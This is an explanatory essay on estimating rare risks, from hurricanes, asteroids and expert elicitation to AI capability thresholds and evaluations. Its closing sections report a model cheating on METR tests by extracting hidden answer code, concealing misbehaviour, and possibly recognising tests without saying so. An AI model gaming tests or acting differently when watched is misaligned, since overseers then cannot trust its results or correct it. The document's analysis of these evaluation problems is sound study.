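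The quiet years are only weak evidence against the forecast. Major hurricanes reach the United States about 0.6 times a year on average, so the chance of none in five years is 5%. If the true rate was 30% higher, as RMS believed, the chance was 2%. The quiet period favours the old rate by only about two and a half to one. Homeowners and insurers had to pay for the higher estimate immediately, decades before hurricane records could show whether it was right.

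### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers can estimate the chance of a disaster that has no precedent in modern records. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Its orbit would bring it close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. The calculated chance of an impact had passed 1% by 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% in February (*2024 YR4*, 2026). Within weeks the estimate had fallen almost to zero.

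The chance rose because better observations had narrowed the asteroid's possible positions without ruling out an impact, not because the asteroid was getting closer to a collision course or anyone had made a mistake. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know an asteroid's path well in some directions but poorly along its orbit, so its possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long, thin line. Suppose every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the line is 1.27 million kilometres long and crosses the Earth, the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and it still crosses the Earth, the chance rises to 3.1%. As further observations shorten the line, it usually stops crossing the Earth.

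Asteroid impact alarms should often grow before they disappear. Of 3,200 asteroids with a well-calibrated 1% chance of impact, 32 should hit, and the estimates for all 32 would have to pass 3.1% on the way to certainty. Since only 1 in 32 asteroids at that level hit, about 1,000 of the 3,200, or roughly one in three, should reach it, and nearly all of those alarms should turn out to be false. Alarms this serious are rare. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid since Apophis to rise above level 2 on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate impact hazards from 0 to 10.

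Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope showed that asteroid 2024 YR4 will not hit the Moon in 2032 (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*). Observations from the ground had excluded an impact on the Earth, but not on the Moon, by the time they ended in March 2025, when the asteroid became too faint to follow. The best prediction of its position then had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres, and the positions that would lead to a lunar impact covered a strip 2,630 kilometres wide, a little over a third of a standard deviation from the centre. Under a bell curve, the chance of landing in that strip is about 4.2%. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 4.3% and predicts that such an impact would leave a crater about a kilometre wide.

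Astronomers would normally have had to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found it when it was about 25 times fainter than the faintest objects ground-based telescopes can detect. It was half a standard deviation from its predicted position, well within the expected error. The new measurements cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32, to 720 kilometres, and put the strip for a lunar impact about 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues now expect the asteroid to miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres.

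Goldman Sachs's 25-standard-deviation days showed that its model was wrong, but 28 standard deviations is a good reason to stop worrying about this asteroid because astronomers know the mechanism. An asteroid moves under gravity, and they have checked the equations against thousands of other bodies. They can also estimate the effects that the equations leave out, such as the very slight push an asteroid gets when sunlight warms it and it gives off heat. De Wit and colleagues calculated that this would increase their uncertainty by only 5%. Three groups among them also measured the telescope's images separately and got consistent positions.

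Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. The asteroid will either hit or miss, and astronomers can find out which by observing it again, without a record of past impacts by similar asteroids. They must still make some judgements, such as how much weight to give observations of different quality, and *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recalculates the impact probability with different weights. But these choices matter less with each new observation. Seismologists also understand roughly why earthquakes happen, but they learn much less from another year of observation because they cannot measure the stress along a fault or see exactly where it will start to break.

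The method works only for asteroids that someone has found. Nobody saw the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 before it arrived. To estimate the danger from undiscovered asteroids, astronomers count the known ones, estimate how many they have missed and work out an average rate of impacts. This is closer to van Dantzig's problem than to tracking 2024 YR4. New telescopes should find many more asteroids of this size, but most will fade from view quickly. De Wit and colleagues warn that there may not be enough telescope time to follow them all, and some could keep a small estimated chance of impact for years because nobody can observe them again.

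## How well experts judge risks

Astronomers could check their estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 within weeks. People who estimate the chance of a chemical leak or an air crash usually have no such check, and they often base at least one of their numbers on judgement. The ammonia teams guessed how often truck drivers leave with the hose still connected, and the FAA's analysts assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would handle a fault correctly. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of expert judgement since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly on events common enough to count.

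### Clinical judgement and statistical formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. A clinician studies the person's file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms an opinion. A statistical formula combines a few facts from the file, such as age and number of previous convictions, using fixed weights. Meehl found about 20 studies in which both methods were used to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would get good grades. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

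*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas in 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the clinicians were more experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

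A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired or distracted person may not. People also tend to treat each case as unique and neglect how similar cases turned out. Goodwin and Wright describe a survey of entrepreneurs in which more than 80% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although only about 33% of new businesses survive.

These results support measurement where there are plenty of past cases to fit a formula to. A parole board has thousands of released prisoners to learn from, while the operators of a new reactor design may have no accidents at all. Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If it gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Rare accidents often involve a fact of this kind, which no formula includes because it has hardly ever mattered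 before. But people overrule formulas too often because they think they have found such a fact, and their predictions become less accurate as a result.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and others whose intuition seemed to work. They spent several years trying to settle their differences, and found in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens next and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people can feel sure of a pattern that does not exist.

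Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They work with a physical system, make forecasts every day and learn the result the next day. The forecasters Brier checked in 1950 were badly overconfident about rain. However, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites a 1985 evaluation in which US National Weather Service forecasters did much better. They predicted some kinds of weather more accurately than the available statistical methods did. They could see the output of those methods before deciding, so the result favours combining measurement and judgement over using measurement alone.

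Practice is not enough if people ignore the feedback or if their own actions distort it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but Wright and colleagues report that they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up, probably because they had no reason to pay attention. They also describe a busy waiter who gives poor service to customers who look stingy, then concludes from their small tips that he can spot a bad tipper.

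Experts need feedback to learn to judge risks well, and rare accidents provide almost none. Suppose a plant manager judges every year that the plant is safe, and the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, the manager has a 97% chance of never seeing one, and each year without one feels like confirmation that the plant is safe. A manager whose plant is a hundred times safer will have much the same experience, so neither can learn from it which kind of plant they run.

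Rare accidents often fail the regularity condition too. Each part of a plant may behave predictably, but major accidents tend to come from combinations of failures that nobody has seen together. But the same person can meet the conditions for one task and not another. A control-room operator who has practised on a realistic simulator may be very good at recognising a leak from the instruments, but that practice does not help them estimate how often leaks lead to a meltdown.

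### Fire commanders and Stanislav Petrov

Klein's best-known research is the strongest evidence for intuition in dangerous situations. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they usually considered only one option, not the two or more the researchers had expected. The commanders recognised the type of fire, thought of a response that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or considered another.

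A fire lieutenant once led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire had been in the basement. No calculation could have helped him in the time he had, but his intuition had a sound basis because he had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was different.

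Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had no such experience to draw on. He was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov later said that he had not been sure, but that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not trust the new satellite system, and knew that ground radar had detected nothing.

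No officer had ever seen a real nuclear attack, so Petrov's judgement did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But he had good reasons, which can be put into numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 10,000, that 1 attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, and that the new satellites produced a false alarm like this one on 1 night in 1,000. In a million nights there would be about one real attack of this kind and 1,000 false alarms. These figures are invented, but a false alarm would still be more likely if any one of them were wrong by a factor of ten.

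People remember Petrov and the lieutenant because they were right. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call told them not to worry, because he was expecting a flight of American bombers. The aircraft were the first wave of the attack on Pearl Harbor. His reasoning was similar to Petrov's, since a friendly flight was much more likely than an attack. Hardly anyone tells stories about commanders who pulled their crews out of buildings that did not collapse. Klein's interviews therefore explain how good commanders decide, but they cannot show how often a hunch is right. To measure that, someone has to record every judgement before its outcome is known.

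### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, did this with political forecasts for about two decades from the mid-1980s. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends and collected over 80,000 probability estimates from them. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same.

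In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts he studied did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

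Tetlock then helped show that some people can do much better. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast about 500 world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project's forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

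The organisers called the top 2% of each year's volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. One of the best, a retired programmer, had a Brier score of 0.22 in his first year and 0.14 in his second. These scores use Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.5. Luck cannot explain the results, because about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

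Mellers and her colleagues suggested four reasons for the superforecasters' success: ability and open-mindedness, skill with probabilities, motivation, and frequent discussion with other good forecasters. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that the superforecasters may simply have known more about current affairs. If so, their skill might not carry over to judging the risk of dam failures. Tetlock also concedes that the tournament did not test very small probabilities.

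### How many forecasts it takes to check a 1% claim

Two forecasters each give many events a 1% chance. The first is well calibrated, so 1% of those events happen, while the second is overconfident and 3% happen. The expected loss from the second forecaster's events is therefore three times as large, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on protection.

If the events are independent, the number that happen follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k events among n forecasts with a true rate of p is

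P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

An examiner could count the events and fail any forecaster with too many. The table gives the chance of a mistake for three lengths of test.

| Forecasts of 1% | Expected events at a true 1% | Expected events at a true 3% | Fail the forecaster at | Good forecaster fails | Overconfident forecaster passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3 or more events | 8% | 42% |
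| 300 | 3 | 9 | 7 or more events | 3% | 20% |
| 520 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 10 or more events | 4% | 5% |

Testing whether events that a forecaster rates at 1% actually happen 1% or 3% of the time takes about 520 resolved questions, if the chance of mistaking either rate for the other is to be 5% or less. That is slightly more questions than the whole IARPA tournament asked in four years, and the forecaster would have to answer "1%" to every one. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 52,000 questions. The events would also have to be independent, and many disasters are not.

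Nobody can tell from track records alone who is good at estimating risks of 1 in 10,000 or one-off risks such as a catastrophe caused by AI. An examiner can only test people on easier questions and hope that the skill carries over.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a form of expert elicitation based on such a test. It is usually called the Classical Model because its scoring resembles a classical statistical test. In *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft*, Goossens, Cooke and colleagues report that over 800 experts had taken part in studies at the university, on subjects that included reactor accidents, volcanoes and falls from ladders.

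The analyst first writes about ten seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not know them. In a study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for instance, one question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

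For each question, an expert gives three figures instead of a single best guess. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many fall into each and calculates

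2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share in each range and pᵢ is the expected share. A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. That chance is the expert's calibration score.

The analyst also scores how informative each expert's ranges are, giving narrower ranges higher scores, because an expert who gives very wide ranges may be well calibrated but not very useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. The table applies the method to two imaginary experts who answered ten questions.

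| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the lowest figure | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle figures | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and highest figures | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the highest figure | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score (assumed) | | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the scores | | 0.68 | 0.028 |
| Share of the weight | | 96% | 4% |

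Expert B is twice as informative but overconfident, since half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so they mostly determine the weights. The analyst also gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Goossens and Cooke explain in *Expert judgement* that the cut-off is needed to ensure that, in the long run, experts can get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe.

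Finally, the experts give the same three kinds of figure for the study's main questions, and the analyst averages their probability distributions using the weights. Averaging the figures themselves would be a mistake. If one expert is 90% sure a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11, averaging their figures gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of the experts' middle figures was 533, while averaging their distributions gave a middle figure close to the true value of 200.

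### Does weighting the experts help?

Analysts could avoid this scoring by giving every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared equal weights with performance weights in 33 studies. They calculated performance weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring better in at least 26 studies would be about 1 in 1,000.

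*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of calibration at the 5% level, so an official who consults a single expert will probably get an overconfident answer.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and compared the real panels with the shuffled ones. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score would have been in the top 5% of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at saying how uncertain they are.

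Earlier tests were less conclusive. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies but none with 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it a 20% chance. If half of the tosses are heads, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if the examiner removes one tail from the record, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The examiner then tests that forecast on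 the removed tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

This answers that objection well, but other doubts remain. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both favourable studies, although he has published the data. The result also depends on the choice of score. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on calibration, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54, but did better overall because their ranges were narrower. A perfectly calibrated forecast would average 0.5, so both did well on calibration. An official planning for a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of equal weights.

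Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two British researchers on judgement, argue that someone with modest knowledge who is good at expressing uncertainty can outscore a real specialist on the seed questions, and that this skill may not carry over to the study's main questions. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that nobody has given a reason why calibration should not carry over. Rae and Alexander note that the argument was still going on 25 years after the method first appeared. Checking the experts' answers to the main questions could settle it, but researchers can rarely observe the true answers, which is why they asked experts.

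Seed questions are an especially poor test of how well experts judge rare events. Ten of them can reveal that an expert's 90% ranges contain only half of the true values, but not that events the expert rates at 1 in 10,000 have a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The method is therefore more useful for estimating the inputs to a risk model, such as how far a cloud of gas will spread, than the chance of the accident itself. Experts sometimes recognise this limit. Goossens and colleagues report that when a Delft researcher asked landfill specialists how likely various parts of a landfill were to fail, they were reluctant to give probabilities because there was too little evidence from the field. She instead asked them which of two failures was more likely, and built a ranking from many such pairs. A ranking can guide inspections, but it cannot show whether even the most likely failure is likely enough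 to worry about.

### Experts and lay people

Risk researchers long believed that experts judge risks accurately while the public overreacts to anything unfamiliar or frightening. Much of the evidence came from a study by Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to mountain climbing. The experts' ratings correlated with the number of deaths per year at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups.

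Wright and colleagues think this study has had too much influence. It had only 15 experts, including a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and nobody is an expert on all 30 subjects. The researchers also asked about "risk" without making it clear that they would compare the answers with death rates. The experts apparently took the word to mean deaths, while the lay groups may also have considered whether people choose the risk and can control it. The lay groups' answers could therefore differ from the death rates even if they were not mistaken about the number of deaths.

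Of the nine studies that compared experts with lay people, hardly any checked which group was closer to the truth. Wright and his colleagues therefore tested life insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living, against a group of students. Both groups ranked causes of death roughly correctly, and both overestimated how common they were. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only at some comparisons, such as judging how many times more deaths one hazard causes than another.

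Life underwriters get little feedback on their judgements, although their experience seems ideal for learning to judge risks. An applicant they wrongly accept may not die until 20 years later, and employers judge trainees by how closely they agree with senior colleagues. Such training can make underwriters consistent with one another without making them accurate. Nuclear safety experts may get no feedback on their estimates of major accidents, so Wright and colleagues argue that nobody should assume those estimates are better than a lay person's.

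The studies compared estimates of how often things happen. They did not test whether people could find a faulty valve or design a better one, so they do not show that a lay person could do a safety engineer's job.

### When safety experts' estimates are valid

Rae and Alexander reviewed this evidence to decide when analysts should rely on experts' estimates of major accidents. They considered three advantages an expert might have. The first is information that others lack, but nobody has enough past cases of rare accidents. The second is general skill at forecasting, but only a track record can show this, and none exists for rare accidents. The third is an understanding of how things work, which they found plausible where the causes are local and well understood. This understanding doesn't depend on having seen many disasters. A structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold a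 given load, and the *Challenger* engineers knew that cold rubber is slow to seal a gap.

One recommended method is to ask several experts and average their answers, which helps if their errors go in different directions. Suppose the true value is 100 and two experts say 60 and 160. Their errors are 40 and 60, but the average of their answers is 110, an error of only 10. If they say 120 and 160 instead, the average is 140, an error of 40, which is no better than the experts' average error. Averaging therefore does not protect against an assumption that a whole profession shares, such as the belief before 2011 that the fault off north-eastern Japan would break one section at a time.

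Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions improve accuracy, and they think such methods make officials too confident. Later results from Cooke's data are a partial exception, since they show that weighting can help with measurable quantities. But these results do not contradict the review's main conclusion that experts' estimates are not fit for use as objective measurements of major accident risk.

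Splitting a problem into smaller questions does not reliably improve estimates either, although fault trees depend on it. Wright and colleagues report an experiment in which people estimated the chances of combinations of events both directly and in parts. Probabilities calculated from the parts were more consistent with one another but no better calibrated. Splitting helps mainly when there are data for some of the parts, as there are for pumps and valves. If every part is a guess and all the guesses are too low, multiplying them makes the error larger.

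Rae and Alexander propose asking experts to describe the causes of an accident, the safeguards against it and the quality of the evidence, and treating disagreement among them as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. Their approach is close to Aven's proposal and Miller's arguments, and it uses experts for what they are most likely to know. But as Rae and Alexander acknowledge, it does not fit regulations that set a numerical limit on risk, because someone must still produce a number to compare with the limit.

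## AI capability tests and the thresholds tied to them

Regulators limit how often a reactor may suffer core damage or an airliner may lose its flight controls. Companies that build advanced AI mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as breaking into well-protected computers without help, rather than for how likely that ability is to lead to harm. They can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the likelihood of harm.

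Under a developer's safety framework, staff run capability evaluations on a new model, compare the results with thresholds written in advance, and apply the safeguards required for the level the model has reached. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to SiliconANGLE, it rates a model's cybersecurity risk as "High" or "Critical" depending on the model's capabilities.

### From a test result to a safeguard

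In July 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached High in self-improvement, the ability to automate AI research. Because of the High ratings, OpenAI added filters that can stop a dangerous answer while the model is producing it, and limited the most sensitive abilities to approved users. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

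People exercise judgement at every step. They choose which harms to consider and which tests should represent them. A test may ask a model to exploit a flaw in one program, while the threshold concerns attacks on real, defended networks, so people have to decide how much the test reveals about such attacks. They also have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is much harder to check than a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours.

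OpenAI does not always wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results "in addition to expert assessments", the company could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the higher Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework requires.

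On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) notes that Astra is the first model OpenAI plans to release at the Critical level, so reaching the threshold changed the conditions for release but did not rule it out.

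By acting when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, OpenAI put the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. NASA did the opposite on the night before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI's approach produces more false alarms, which seems acceptable when a false alarm means a few weeks' delay. But "cannot rule out", like "unlikely" in Hubbard's example, can mean different probabilities to different managers, who could then make different decisions from the same test results.

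Developers can also change what a threshold requires. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if others carry on. But the decision to pause now depends partly on how Anthropic judges its rivals' progress, which it cannot measure by testing its own models.

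In September 2026 Anthropic judged the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 to be "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Paté-Cornell's objection to describing risk with adjectives applies here, since "low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry it out. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps, known as uplift, is to give AI to some people and not to others, then compare their results.

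*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

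Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The range is this wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rate without AI, doubling the odds of success would have produced nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a difference of that size. An 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group.

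Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent both with AI making no difference (a ratio of 1) and with AI doubling the success rate (a ratio of 2). The model gives a 14.5% chance that AI does not help. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AI more than doubles success is about 13%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

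Some details suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial also tested some forecasts, which is rare in this field. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The forecasters badly overestimated how well novices would do, although the trial was too small to rule out their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate.

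Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models and more practised users could do better. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Such trials also take so long that the models tested are old by the time the results appear. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February.

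### Time horizons and the problem of cheating

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model runs.

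METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures, much like the curve that statisticians fitted to the Shuttle's O-rings. In a simplified form, the odds of success are

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

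For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 went much less well. METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

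| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

None of the three methods for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats a stolen answer as evidence of programming skill, although the ability to steal the answer is a warning sign for someone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

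Even without cheating, the measurement becomes unreliable once a model can do most of the tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so when it rarely fails, estimating the horizon means extending the curve far beyond the longest task tested. Van Dantzig had the same problem when he used fifty years of tides to estimate a flood expected once in 34,000 years. METR could write longer tasks, but timing an expert on a 270-hour task would take nearly seven working weeks.

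METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from scores OpenAI had shared from other tests and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This is a sensible way to judge an ordinary new model, but it would work poorly for one that broke the trend, which is the case that matters most. METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

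### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a valve, a language model can behave differently when it is being tested, because its behaviour depends on the text it is given and a test often contains signs that it is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise these signs evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test and less well otherwise, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

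Running more tests does not solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of such behaviour is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 100. The developer usually does not know what share of the tests the model recognised.

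Testers can look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing group, found Sol far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to write that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that it had.

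METR's interpretation of Sol's bad behaviour shows how hard such evidence is to use. METR found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and called this "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. It reasoned that testers who could see these faults so easily would probably also notice a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that no test result, good or bad, settles whether a model is safe. METR thinks that telling a better-behaved model from one that hides its behaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers do not normally have before a release.

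### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

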